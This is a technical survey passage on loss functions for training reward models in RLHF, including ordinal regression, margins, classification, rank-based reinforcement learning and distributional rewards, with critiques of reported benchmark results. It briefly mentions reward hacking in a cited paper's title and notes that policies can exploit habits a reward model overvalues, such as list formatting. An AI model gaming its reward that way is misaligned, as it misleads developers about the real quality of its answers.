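Ordinal regression, a standard method for ordered categories, learns the spacing of the grades from the data. *Beyond Binary Preferences*, by Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, applies it to the gap between two answers' scores. Three grades in each direction and a neutral label make seven categories, so six cut points divide the possible gaps into seven intervals.

With cut points at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3, a gap above 3 falls in the "much better" interval and a gap between 1.5 and 3 in the "better" interval. Raters are noisy, so the model assigns probabilities to the grades:

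P(much better) = 1 − σ(3 − Δ)

P(better) = σ(3 − Δ) − σ(1.5 − Δ)

and so on down the scale. At Δ = 2 these are 0.27 and 0.35. The likelihood loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the grade that the raters chose.

For the top grade, this is again the margin loss, with the highest cut point as the margin. Meta's margin of 3 for "significantly better" amounts to setting that cut point by hand. Each lower grade has a cut point on both sides. For "better", the gradient is zero at a gap of 2.25, halfway between the two cut points, and training reduces any larger gap.

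Afsharrad and colleagues also test an all-threshold loss, which Rennie and Srebro proposed for ordinal data in 2005. It sums one logistic loss per cut point ζ, which is −log σ(Δ − ζ) if the label lies above the cut point and −log σ(ζ − Δ) if it lies below. It does not model the rater's probabilities. The table gives both gradients at Δ = 2 for different possible labels for A over C.

| Label | Probability | Likelihood gradient | All-threshold gradient |
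|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | 0.27 | −0.731 | −1.403 |
| Better | 0.35 | −0.109 | −0.403 |
| Slightly better | 0.20 | +0.440 | +0.597 |
| No preference | 0.11 | +0.742 | +1.597 |

The all-threshold loss penalizes large mistakes more heavily than the likelihood loss. If the model scored C higher by 2 and the label were still "much better", the all-threshold gradient would be −4.60, compared with −0.99 for the likelihood loss.

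Training adjusts the cut points together with the network. To keep them in order, the program stores the distances between neighbouring cut points as exponentials, which are always positive. The cut points also need a penalty, because the scale can drift as it does under the plain loss. If every gap already lies in the right interval, multiplying all scores and cut points by the same number above 1 leaves every gap in its interval and lowers the loss. Afsharrad and colleagues therefore add λ times the sum of the squared cut points to the loss. Training was stable with λ between 0.1 and 5, and the scores of chosen answers settled between about 0 and 2 with λ at 0.1 or 1.

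The penalty weakens the claim that this method learns all its parameters from the data. The data determine the relative spacing of the cut points, but when a network can fit nearly all its training labels, the overall scale depends largely on λ, which the team tuned for each model and dataset.

Another choice is whether to make the cut points symmetric around zero. If "A much better than C" means the same as "C much worse than A", they should be symmetric, and the method needs three free cut points instead of six. Asymmetric cut points could account for raters favouring one position on the screen. HelpSteer2's raters preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, either because they slightly favoured the second position or because the second answer was slightly better on average. The symmetric version still scored higher in 10 of 12 comparisons, so any position bias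 seems too small to justify the extra parameters.

### How well ordinal regression works

Afsharrad and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each of two datasets, HelpSteer2 and its successor, HelpSteer3, which makes six settings. The table gives each loss's mean score across all six and, in brackets, the number of settings in which it scored highest.

| Loss | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
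|---|---|---|
| Margin | 75.4 (0) | 62.8 (1) |
| Scaled | 76.8 (2) | 62.0 (0) |
| Soft label | 73.8 (1) | 59.9 (0) |
| Likelihood, symmetric | 78.5 (3) | 63.8 (4) |
| Likelihood, asymmetric | 75.1 (0) | 60.1 (0) |
| All-threshold | 75.3 (0) | 60.7 (1) |

The symmetric likelihood loss scores highest on both benchmarks, but it leads the next best loss by less than two points on RewardBench and one point on RM-Bench. The other two ordinal losses do no better than the margin loss. A sound statistical model doesn't seem enough to explain the symmetric loss's advantage, since the asymmetric version also has one and performs worse.

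All these results come from a single random seed. When the team tested corrupted labels, shifting every training label by one level, up or down at random, gave a RewardBench average of 84.6, slightly above the 84.3 for clean labels. Shifting only three-quarters of the labels gave 80.8. Less corruption is very unlikely to do more harm, so a difference of three or four points between two runs may be due to chance.

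The set-up may also have favored the ordinal losses. Their cut points sometimes jumped during training, and the team excluded checkpoints from those periods when it selected the final models. The HelpSteer2 training set used here also has 8,677 pairs, compared with NVIDIA's 6,766, apparently because it includes the pairs with no overall preference. An ordinal loss can learn from these pairs, but a scaled loss gives them zero weight.

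The main comparison does not include a plain pairwise model. One appears only in a separate error analysis, where it misorders 433 RewardBench pairs and the symmetric ordinal model misorders 282. This 35% reduction is larger than most of the differences in the table, but the counts are hard to reconcile with the benchmark scores. With 282 errors on 2,985 pairs, accuracy would be 90.6%, but the reported average for the same method is 84.3%. RewardBench averages over categories of different sizes, which could explain some of the gap.

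Afsharrad and colleagues put more emphasis on the size of the errors. When the plain model scores the wrong answer higher, the gap averages 3.83, compared with 0.50 for the ordinal model, a fall of 87%. They conclude that the ordinal model is less often confidently wrong. But the two models' raw scores are on different scales, because the penalty keeps the ordinal model's scores small and nothing limits the plain model's. Dividing all the plain model's scores by 7.6 would produce the same fall without changing any ranking. The largest errors, about 20 and 2.5, differ by a factor of 8, which is close to what a change of scale alone would give. A fair test would compare the size of each model's errors with the size of its gaps on correctly ranked pairs.

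The best evidence that the method learns preference strength is how well it predicts the grades. On 448 held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, the symmetric model predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and was within one level 72.5% of the time. To test whether cut points could be added after training, the team fitted them to models already trained with the other losses. The best of these models reached 16.1% and 48.7% on the same measures.

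This gap does not settle whether joint training is necessary. About 21% of the test pairs have no overall preference, so a program that always answered "no preference" would beat every finished model on exact grades. If the test pairs follow the proportions in the full dataset, it would also come within one level about 55% of the time. The finished models did much better on the training pairs, where the margin model came within one level 77.8% of the time. This is probably because the team fitted the cut points to score gaps on pairs that the networks had already trained on for five epochs, and such gaps tend to be larger than those on new pairs. Fitting the six cut points to a few hundred held-out pairs would be a better test.

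### Inferring strength without grades

Most preference datasets contain no grades, so some methods try to infer preference strength from other information. *ResponseRank* uses signals such as how quickly a rater decided, since people tend to choose faster when the difference is obvious. Some raters are faster than others, so the method first groups the comparisons, for example by rater. Within each group, it sorts the comparisons from strongest to weakest preference and adds an imaginary last item with a gap of 0. It then applies the Plackett-Luce loss to the score gaps, just as a listwise loss applies it to the scores.

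Suppose a group has only the comparisons A over C (strong) and A over B (weak), with gaps of 2 and 1. These gaps and the imaginary item's 0 match the scores in the earlier Plackett-Luce example, so the likelihood is again 0.486. The gradient for A over C is −0.335, nearly three times its value under the plain loss, and the gradient for A over B is −0.024 instead of −0.269. The loss thus pushes the strong preference to have the larger gap, without specifying how much larger. With one comparison per group, it is identical to the plain loss, so comparisons with no strength signal can stay in the training set.

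Kaufmann and colleagues also propose a way to measure whether a model has learned how strongly one answer is preferred, which pairwise accuracy does not show. They correlate the absolute differences between true qualities with the absolute differences between predicted scores. In the running example, the raters' differences of 1, 2 and 3 and the model's differences of 1, 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.87. The true qualities are known only in simulations. In simulations with simulated response times, their training method needed 61% to 83% as much data as the plain loss to match it.

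Results with real raters depended heavily on how preference strength was measured. The experiments used MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair, and results were averaged over 30 runs. Ranking the pairs by how well the four raters agreed improved RewardBench 2 scores by 3.0 points over the plain loss. Using the raters' own statements of whether their preference was slight or clear improved scores by only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.414). Response times did not help, perhaps because they included time spent writing justifications, which was unrelated to the difficulty of the choice.

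This last result is a reason for caution about every loss in this section that relies on stated grades. The evidence is limited, though, because the experiment used two grades, fewer than HelpSteer2's three, and only pairs with different grades can form a ranking. Ranking by agreement succeeded, but the baseline used no strength information, so the experiment does not show whether this is better than training on the individual votes. Four separate votes on a pair contain the same information as their level of agreement, and the plain loss can use it if all four stay in the training set.

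Other methods calculate a margin for each pair. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) estimates preference differences without detailed human labels, and reports that training with margins makes reward models more accurate. Li, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *APLOT*, give large margins to the pairs that the model finds hard. For chosen answer i and rejected answer j in a training batch, they define a cost

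C_ij = γ · S_ij + (1 − γ) · (1 − σ(Δ_ij))

where S is the similarity of the two hidden states and Δ_ij is the gap between the two scores. The best setting was γ = 0.5. Two answers with a similarity of 0.9 and equal scores then have a cost of 0.70, and two with a similarity of 0.3 and a gap of 4 have a cost of 0.16.

An optimal transport algorithm matches the chosen answers in the batch to the rejected ones at a low total cost, splitting each answer's weight among several partners. The margin for a pair is the cost of its chosen answer's matches, so it depends partly on answers to other prompts. Taken literally, the published formulas give each answer a weight of 1/N in a batch of N pairs, so no margin could exceed 1/N. Margins that small wouldn't matter, so the code presumably rescales them.

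A 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on 40,000 comparisons scored 74.1 on RewardBench with APLOT and 64.5 with the plain loss, though Li and colleagues took the second score from an earlier publication. The advantage was not consistent. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model that they trained with APLOT on Skywork's preference data scored 92.1 on RewardBench, slightly below the 92.5 of Skywork's own model of the same size, but it scored higher on RM-Bench, with 71.7 against 70.1. In best-of-n sampling, the answers that APLOT selected kept improving up to about 400 candidates, as judged by a larger reward model, while those selected with several of the other losses levelled off or got worse.

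These margins are the reverse of Meta's, which were largest for the most obvious pairs. Cheng and colleagues also limit the score gap on easy pairs. When a real video is paired with a generated one, they stop widening the gap once it exceeds a running average of the gaps on harder pairs. They worry that the model would otherwise learn superficial signs of generated video and become less sensitive to fine differences.

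Opposite margins both seem to help, perhaps partly because a margin has benefits unrelated to the strength of preferences. In the Gemma experiment, a constant margin of 1 for every pair, which contains no information about strength, raised the RewardBench score from 64.5 to 66.1. Comparing a graded margin only with the plain loss therefore exaggerates what the grades contribute. A fairer comparison would also include a constant margin, or the same grades shuffled, as Kaufmann and colleagues did with their strength signals.

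## The view that only the order of answers matters

Margins, soft labels and cut points are all meant to make the distances between scores accurate. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model does not need accurate distances. Developers use it to find better answers, so it only has to rank answers correctly, and any strictly increasing transformation of the true reward does that. In the running example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C would work as well as the raters' 4, 3 and 1, and so would 100, 1 and 0.

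The argument comes from classification, where accuracy often matters more than calibrated probabilities. A network that is 99% confident but right 90% of the time is overconfident but still useful. In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, the conference version of the paper, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) ask only for "a reliable signal for ranking LLM outputs at inference" from a reward model.

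### Order consistency

A learned reward r̂ has the same order as the true reward r if, for any two answers of different quality,

(r̂(x₁, y₁) − r̂(x₂, y₂)) · (r(x₁, y₁) − r(x₂, y₂)) > 0

The prompts x₁ and x₂ may differ. Nobody observes r, so Sun and colleagues define order consistency as the probability that the model ranks a pair the same way the rater did. When both answers are to the same prompt, this is pairwise accuracy.

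Raters make mistakes, so the definition needs an assumption about their errors. Sun and colleagues assume that a rater picks the truly better answer with a probability that rises from 0.5 towards 1 as the difference in quality grows. The Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models are special cases. Under this assumption, the correct label is more likely than the wrong one for every pair, so the true ordering agrees with more labels, on average, than any other ordering.

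A model that falls short of this ideal can misorder a pair only if it disagrees with the label or the label is wrong. If it disagrees with 10% of labels and 5% of labels are wrong, it misorders at most 15% of pairs. Sun and colleagues prove a more elaborate bound, but it requires the model to agree with more than 85% of labels. No model can do that on new pairs if more than 15% of labels are wrong, so the bound does not cover data that noisy.

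Training cannot directly minimise the number of misordered pairs, because a tiny change in a score usually leaves that number unchanged and the gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere. The pairwise logistic loss is a smooth substitute. Every misordered pair has a loss of at least log 2, or 0.693, so the share of misordered pairs is at most the average loss divided by 0.693. For example, if the average loss is 0.2, the model misorders at most 29% of pairs. The logistic loss also trains the model to predict accurate probabilities, which Sun and colleagues consider unnecessary and potentially harder than ordering the answers.

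Correcting the order of one pair can change the order of others, because all answers share the network's parameters. *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two features per answer and a linear score. Answer a has features (1, 0), b has (2, 0) and c has (0, 1). Training on a label that ranks a above b lowers the weight on the first feature, which also lowers the score of a. If the weights move from (0.5, 0.4) to (−0.1, 0.4), a overtakes b but drops below c, even though nobody compared c with a or b.

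### Classifying answers one at a time

If only the order matters, other losses can replace the logistic one. Sun and colleagues propose to split up the pairs, label every chosen answer 1 and every rejected answer 0, and train an ordinary classifier on single answers. Its logit, the number that the sigmoid turns into a probability, becomes the reward. For one pair the loss is

L = −log σ(r_c) − log(1 − σ(r_r))

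This loss is the binary cross-entropy that developers use for right and wrong answers, except that the label is whether an answer won its comparison instead of whether it was correct. If the classifier gives the chosen answer a positive logit and the rejected one a negative logit, the order is right. The order can also be right when one of the classifications is wrong, such as when the chosen answer gets a logit of 2 and the rejected one gets 1.

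In the running example, A wins both its comparisons, B wins one and loses one, and C loses both. At the current scores of 2, 1 and 0, the derivatives are −0.24 for A, +0.46 for B and +1.00 for C. Training therefore raises A's score and lowers the other two, whereas the pairwise loss leaves B's score unchanged. If each answer's score could change independently, B's would settle at 0, because B wins half its comparisons.

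The practical advantage of classification is that it works with any classifier. The pairwise loss requires a model that scores both answers and trains on the difference, and Sun and colleagues used a neural network for this. For classification, they could also use LightGBM, a standard library for decision trees.

### What the logit estimates

The classifier estimates an answer's chance of winning against a randomly drawn opponent. If r is the answer's true quality and r_j that of opponent j, the Bradley-Terry model makes this chance

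P(win) = average over j of σ(r − r_j)

A better answer has a higher chance of beating every opponent, so if all answers face the same pool of opponents, the logit of the win rate puts them in the right order. However, it does not preserve the distances between them. Suppose half the opponents have quality −2 and half have quality 2. Answers of quality 0, 2 and 4 then win 50%, 74% and 94% of the time. Their logits are 0, 1.05 and 2.74, so two equal steps in quality become steps of 1.05 and 1.69.

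*ThoughtProbe* (2025), which uses a classifier to guide a language model's search for solutions, claims that the logit differs from the Bradley-Terry reward only by a constant. The example contradicts this claim, which holds only in special cases, such as when every opponent is equally good. Sun and colleagues prove the weaker statement that the logit is at least r minus a constant.

A more serious problem arises when answers face different opponents, as in ordinary preference data, where both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt. Suppose an easy prompt typically gets answers of quality 3 and a hard prompt answers of quality 0. An answer of quality 3 to the easy prompt wins half its comparisons and gets a logit of 0. An answer of quality 1 to the hard prompt wins 73% of the time and gets a logit of 1, although it is worse. The logit measures an answer's quality relative to other answers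 to the same prompt, so a filter with a fixed threshold between 0 and 1 would keep the worse answer and discard the better one.

Best-of-n sampling avoids this error because all the candidates answer the same prompt, but it is still subject to a subtler one. Suppose length and accuracy matter equally within a prompt, but typical length varies widely between prompts. Length then predicts winning poorly across the whole dataset, so a simple classifier gives it too little weight. The pairwise loss avoids this because whatever the two answers have in common cancels out. Given enough data, a classifier flexible enough to learn the typical length for each kind of prompt would also avoid it.

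### The 12,000-run experiment

Sun and colleagues compared the approaches in more than 12,000 training runs. The answers came from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without fine-tuning on demonstrations from GPT-4. The prompts came from two Anthropic datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness, each with about 42,000 training prompts and 2,300 test prompts.

The team used an existing reward model, the gold reward, in place of human raters. It picked the better answer with probability σ(βd), where d is the difference in gold reward and β sets the simulated rater's accuracy. Raising β from 0.5 to 10 lowered the error rate from 38% to 5%. Training sets ranged from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons. To test each trained reward model, the team had it choose the best of 500 answers to each test prompt and measured how much the gold reward of the chosen answers improved over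 the base model.

The classifiers did better than the pairwise loss overall, and their results fell less as the share of wrong labels rose. The pairwise loss did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. With β fixed at 1, the classifiers outperformed it at every training set size.

This result is surprising because the simulated raters follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, apart from the scale β. The pairwise loss therefore assumes the correct model of the data and should perform better than classification with enough comparisons. It must have performed worse because of limited data or the details of training. Sun and colleagues used one untuned configuration for all the neural networks, which may have suited classification better.

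The experiment also only partly resembles practice. The reward models were decision trees or three-layer networks trained on fixed embeddings from Gemma 2B. *Reusing Embeddings* (2025) argues that this set-up needs little computation, is stable and is easy to reproduce. Each run took under half an hour on one processor core, which made 12,000 runs practical. But developers usually train the whole language model, and a loss that suits a small network on fixed embeddings may not keep its advantage there.

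The experiment did not use reinforcement learning either. Best-of-500 depends only on which answer scores highest, so the experiment shows that classifiers can rank answers well but cannot show whether the distances between scores matter.

### Comparing answers across prompts

Sun and colleagues give a statistical reason to compare answers to different prompts. Such answers tend to differ more in quality, and raters make fewer mistakes when the difference is larger. Suppose the quality of answers to a prompt varies around that prompt's average with a standard deviation of 1, and the averages also have a standard deviation of 1. A simulated rater with β = 1 then labels about 73% of pairs correctly when the answers share a prompt and 78% when they do not. Sun and colleagues prove that labels for pairs from different prompts are at least as accurate as labels for pairs from the same prompt for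 any symmetric, single-peaked distribution of quality, provided that the rater's accuracy rises more and more slowly as the difference in quality grows.

The gain in accuracy is partly irrelevant, since some of the additional difference comes from the prompts. A label that mainly reflects which question was easier doesn't help choose among answers to one question. Pairs that mixed prompts still gave better reward models, mainly when the answers to one prompt were similar. To vary the similarity, Sun and colleagues used the gold reward to score ten answers per prompt. Same-prompt pairs of the two middle-ranked answers often produced reward models that brought no improvement. With pairs of the best and worst answers, mixing prompts made little difference.

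Mixing prompts has another benefit for a classifier, because every answer is then compared with answers from the same pool. A good answer to an easy prompt is no longer compared only with other good answers, so its logit can reflect its quality.

### Hinge and focal losses

Two other losses from classification keep the pairs and concentrate on those that the model gets wrong or nearly wrong. The hinge loss, familiar from support vector machines, is

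L = max(0, m − Δ)

where m is a margin, often 1. Its derivative with respect to the gap Δ is −1 while the gap is below m and zero afterwards. In the running example the gaps are 1, 1 and 2, so with m = 1 the loss is zero and training stops.

The focal loss, which Lin and colleagues introduced in 2017 for detecting objects in images, multiplies the logistic loss by a factor that shrinks as the model becomes more confident of the right order:

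L = −(1 − σ(Δ))^γ · log σ(Δ)

With γ = 0, the focal loss is the pairwise logistic loss. With γ = 2, a common choice, the gradient at a gap of 2 is −0.005 instead of −0.119, so pairs that are already in order have almost no effect on training. At a gap of −2, the gradient is −1.08, slightly larger than the logistic loss's −0.88. Skywork's developers have tested both hinge and focal losses on reward models.

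Disagreement among raters shows how far these losses discard distances. The table gives the gap between A and B that minimises the expected loss for different shares of raters preferring A.

| Share preferring A | Logistic | Focal, γ = 2 | Hinge, m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.15 | 1 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.41 | 1 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 1.10 | 1 |

All three losses rank A first. Under the focal loss, the gap still grows with agreement but understates it. Under the hinge loss, the gap depends only on which answer has the majority, which is all that order consistency requires.

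### When the size of rewards matters

The argument is correct for best-of-n sampling. An increasing transformation leaves the highest-scoring answer highest, so the system returns the same text. The argument is also correct for a policy that can choose freely for every prompt, since it would always give the top-scoring answer.

Real policies face trade-offs, and reinforcement learning resolves them by average reward. Suppose one policy always earns 2, and another earns 0 half the time and 3 the other half. The first has the higher average, 2 against 1.5. Squaring the rewards keeps 0, 2 and 3 in the same order, but the averages become 4 and 4.5, so reinforcement learning now favors the second policy.

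Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, establish exactly which changes are safe. Two reward functions rank all policies alike by expected reward only if

r′(x, y) = a · r(x, y) + b(x), with a > 0

The shift b can differ from prompt to prompt, so it can account for the offset that the pairwise loss leaves undetermined. The factor a must be the same for every prompt, and no nonlinear transformation is safe.

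They also prove that no method that learns only which answer is better can always find the best policy. Suppose one policy corrects a dangerous medical error and another improves the style of a different answer. Two developers can agree on which answer is better for each prompt but disagree about which improvement matters more. Their comparison data are identical, so any algorithm must choose the same policy for both, and that policy will be wrong for one of them. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) also concludes that comparisons cannot identify exactly which answer brings the most welfare, though a policy trained on them may come close.

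The proof treats each comparison as noiseless, so it leaves out what disagreement among raters might reveal about how much better one answer is than another. Whitfill and Slocum make the familiar objection that raters can agree as readily on trivial differences as on important ones.

They address this by asking raters how much they would pay for the better answer, and fitting the gap between the two answers' scores to that amount with squared error. Five raters gave more than 25,000 such judgements, and reported that each took 6% to 10% longer than a plain comparison. In a small test with two policies that differed on three prompts, the method favoured the policy that the rater preferred overall in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on binary preferences. The same raters supplied both the payment amounts and the overall preferences, which may have helped the two to agree.

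With a full language model, the payments hardly changed the share of held-out pairs on which the policy favoured the better answer (51.6% against 51.1%), but they raised it from 52.8% to 56.7% when each pair was weighted by its payment. As the theory predicts, the additional information changes which mistakes the policy makes more than how many it makes. In both experiments the policy learned directly from the labels, without a separate reward model.

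Distances between rewards matter even for a single prompt when training includes the usual KL penalty for departing from a reference model, because the gap between two rewards then sets the odds between the two answers. With a penalty weight of 1 and two answers that are equally likely under the reference model, a gap of 1 gives the better answer a probability of 73%, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Tripling every reward therefore has the same effect as cutting the penalty to a third. A developer can undo a uniform change of scale by adjusting the penalty, but can't undo a change that stretches some gaps and shrinks others this way.

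Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, make deliberate use of such a transformation. They train a reward model with the pairwise logistic loss and then replace its score by

u = log σ(r − r_ref)

where r_ref is the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. The result rises steeply for answers worse than the reference and flattens out for better ones. Consider two answers that beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. Training on r multiplies the odds in favour of the second by 10, and training on u multiplies them by only 1.01.

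For any one prompt, r and u rank all answers the same way, so if only order mattered, there would be no reason to choose between them. Yet the policies trained on u were better at every distance from the starting model, according to both a larger reward model and a prompted language model. They also relied less on habits that the reward model overvalued, such as formatting answers as lists. Subtracting the reference score without the log-sigmoid made no difference, as the formula for safe changes implies. Applying the log-sigmoid without a reference made results worse, because each prompt's arbitrary offset then determined where the curve flattened.

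This is clear evidence that reward size matters in reinforcement learning, but it does not show that the logistic loss's own distances are right, since the policies improved when the team changed those distances. Accurate probabilities are still useful here, because u is the log of the probability of beating the reference and means little if that probability is badly wrong.

### Reinforcement learning on ranks

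Another response is to change the reinforcement learning algorithm so that it uses only the order of the answers. *GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) replaces the standardised rewards of GRPO with values based on rank. The best answer to a prompt gets 2, the worst gets −2, and the others are evenly spaced between them. These values, called advantages, determine how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of each answer.

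For scores of 2, 1.99 and −50, GRPO gives the first two answers advantages that both round to 0.71, while GOPO gives them 2 and 0. GOPO's larger gap is better only if the reward model orders answers reliably even when their scores nearly tie.

Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters with GOPO and GRPO, on summarisation and chat, and had GPT-5 compare the results. GOPO's win rate was above 50% at most checkpoints, peaked at 62%, and averaged 54% at the last checkpoints. GOPO also matched GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps.

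Some of that speed may come from larger steps rather than from the use of ranks. By the team's formula, with eight answers per prompt, the random part of GOPO's update has a squared size 1.7 times that of GRPO's, because GOPO's advantages are more spread out. Both methods used the same learning rate, so GOPO was taking larger steps. A comparison with rescaled ranks, or with a higher learning rate for GRPO, would separate the two effects. *ODRPO* (2026), which treats graded rewards as ordered levels, also reports gains and attributes them to less distortion by outlying rewards.

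Ranks within a group do not show whether any of its answers is good. *CoRPO* (2025) points out that when GRPO subtracts the group's average from graded rewards, a wrong answer can get a positive advantage by beating worse ones. With ranks, this happens whenever every answer in the group is wrong, since the best of them always gets 2.

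## Losses that predict more than one number per answer

A single score can't show how much raters disagree about an answer. Squared error trains the model to predict only the average rating. With the pairwise logistic loss, a score gap near zero can mean either that two answers are almost the same or that raters disagree about which is better. The individual ratings behind HelpSteer2 show that such disagreement is common.

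A single score also doesn't show how reliable it is. A reward model will score a legal contract even if its training data contained nothing similar. Statisticians call uncertainty from disagreement among raters aleatoric, and uncertainty from having too little data epistemic. Collecting more data reduces only epistemic uncertainty.

### Means and spreads

The smallest extension gives the model two outputs per answer, a mean r and a standard deviation s. Suppose that raters' impressions of an answer follow a normal distribution with this mean and spread. The difference between two independent impressions is then also normal, and the chance that a rater prefers A to B is

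P(A over B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

The loss is the negative log probability of the rater's choice. If every answer has the same fixed spread, this is Thurstone's 1927 model.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that preferences alone can't determine both the means and the spreads. Multiplying all of them by the same positive number leaves every probability unchanged. For example, if 60% of raters prefer A, spreads of 1 with a gap of 0.36 between the means fit just as well as spreads of 4 with a gap of 1.43. The multiplier can differ between prompts, because both answers in a pair normally respond to the same prompt. A larger spread on one prompt than on another therefore doesn't necessarily mean that raters disagree more.

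One method adds two coarse labels per answer, which record whether its quality reaches a low threshold and a high one. The chance of reaching a threshold τ is Φ((r − τ)/s), so two thresholds give two equations for the mean r and the spread s. With thresholds of 1 and 3, an answer that reaches the first 84% of the time and the second 16% of the time has a mean of 2 and a spread of 1. If the rates are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 2 but the spread is 2.

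Fang and colleagues report better results than their baselines on four datasets with divided raters, including HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, both in tests of the reward model and after best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning. They cite an earlier study by Frick (2025) in which a Gaussian reward model performed about as well as Bradley-Terry. However, Fang and colleagues take their threshold labels from the scores of another reward model or a judge model, and each answer gets only one label per threshold. The network can learn a rate such as 84% only by pooling answers with similar hidden states. The spread must therefore reflect how hard those scores are to predict as well as how much people disagree.

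### Quantiles

A normal distribution has one peak, so it can't describe an answer that half the raters love and half hate. Quantile regression makes no assumption about the shape. The τ-quantile is the value below which a share τ of the ratings fall. For a rating s and a predicted quantile q, the loss is

L = τ · (s − q) if s ≥ q, and L = (1 − τ) · (q − s) if s < q

With τ = 0.5, the quantile loss is half the absolute error, and the best prediction is the median. With τ = 0.1, the loss for predicting a point too high is nine times the loss for predicting a point too low, so the best prediction is near the bottom of the ratings. If four raters give an answer a 4 and a fifth gives it a 0, the 10% quantile is 0.

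*Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) applied this loss to the design of ArmoRM, which combines 19 attribute scores using weights that depend on the prompt. ArmoRM has one output per attribute, while Dorka's model has 19 outputs per attribute, for the quantiles from 5% to 95%. It computes the reward's quantiles as weighted sums of the attributes' quantiles. Dorka's model scored 91.2 on RewardBench and ArmoRM scored 90.8, a difference that could easily be chance with about 3,000 test pairs.

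A weighted sum of quantiles is not a mixture distribution, although Dorka describes the result as one, with separate peaks for conflicting views. If one attribute is certain to score 0 and another is certain to score 1, equal weights put every quantile at 0.5, while a mixture would have peaks at 0 and 1. The combined distribution can still have two peaks if a single attribute has them.

The distribution is more useful for avoiding answers that some people would find terrible. Dorka trained one policy on the mean reward and another on the average of −e^(−λr) over the quantiles, which penalises low scores heavily. With λ = 1, an answer equally likely to score 0 or 4 gets the same value as one certain to score about 0.7, although its mean is 2. The second policy had higher scores in the lowest quantiles and a similar mean. Dorka used the same reward model to train and score the policies, so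 these results don't establish that people would see fewer terrible answers.

### Distributions over rating levels

Quantile regression needs answers with ratings. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a model to output a distribution over ratings from preferences alone. The model keeps its language-modelling head and reads a prompt that asks for a rating from 1 to 9. Its probabilities for the nine digits, rescaled to add up to 1, form the distribution. If p_c and p_r are the distributions for the chosen and rejected answers, and the two ratings are independent, then

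P(chosen over rejected) = Σᵢ p_c(i) · [p_r(1) + … + p_r(i − 1)]

The loss is the negative logarithm of a sum over the possible ratings. The term for rating i is the probability that the chosen answer gets rating i and the rejected answer gets a lower rating.

Bradley-Terry is a special case in which ratings fall on a continuous scale instead of nine levels. Each answer's rating follows a Gumbel distribution that has the same shape for every answer and is shifted only by the answer's score. The chance that one answer's rating exceeds another's is then σ(Δ), as in the derivation of the pairwise logistic loss.

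When the shape of the predicted distribution can vary too, the answer more likely to win a comparison may have the lower mean. Suppose answer A has a 40% chance of scoring 9 and a 60% chance of scoring 3, while answer B always scores 4. A beats B only 40% of the time, but A's mean is 5.4. Training uses the win probability, but the finished model ranks answers by their mean, so it would put A first.

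Equal ratings count as a win for neither answer, so two answers whose ratings are spread evenly over the nine levels each have only a 44% chance of beating the other. Moving probability to higher ratings for the chosen answer, or to lower ones for the rejected answer, provably never increases the loss. This pushes the two distributions towards opposite ends of the scale, but the loss doesn't give any rating an absolute meaning. For example, it is zero if the chosen answer is certain to get a 2 and the rejected one a 1. Any absolute meaning has to come from what the language model learned about such ratings before this training, or from extra labels. A second version of the method adds labels that steer good answers towards 7–9, normal ones towards 4–6 and bad ones towards 1–3.

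The 32-billion-parameter version without quality labels averaged 74.2 over RewardBench, RMB and the two parts of PPE, compared with 71.3 for GPT-4o, the best earlier model in the comparison. Training the same base model with the pairwise logistic loss instead lowered results by 1.1 to 2.1 points, so the loss explains only part of that lead. The version with quality labels averaged almost the same, 73.9.

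A smaller test on role-play data used a 7-billion-parameter model. The plain pairwise loss scored 63.5, a pairwise loss with a margin 64.2, the ordinal loss 64.3, and the ordinal loss with quality labels 65.4. Without quality labels, predicting a distribution helped about as much as adding a margin.

### Uncertainty from limited data

None of these distributions separates disagreement from a lack of training data. Researchers usually estimate the uncertainty due to a lack of data, called epistemic uncertainty, with an ensemble, either of whole reward models or of small output networks that share one language model. Where their scores for an answer differ widely, the average score is unreliable. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes a method that needs less compute. It replaces the weights of the last linear layer with a normal distribution over possible weights.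 Computing the uncertainty then takes one pass through the network and one multiplication by a d × d matrix, where d is the number of features. With 4,096 features, the matrix step adds about 17 million multiplications to the billions in the pass.

The same paper criticizes the Bradley-Terry loss for turning preferences of 51% and 99% into the same hard label. But rounding the votes causes this problem, since the loss works equally well with the share of votes as a soft label.

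*RewardUQ* (2026) compares the accuracy and calibration of several ensemble and Bayesian methods. Model size and starting point had the largest effect on performance. Most earlier studies started from general language models, and the paper concludes that many would have got better results with a model already tuned for reward modelling.

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, combine a Bayesian output with a restriction on the features that can influence the score. The reward is

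r = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … + θ_KΦ_K

where θ holds the strengths of K factors in one answer and Φ holds the weights of those factors, which all answers share. All these numbers are zero or positive, and the model outputs a distribution for each. Training draws random values from the distributions and minimises

L = average of −log σ(Δ) + η · [KL(θ) + KL(Φ)]

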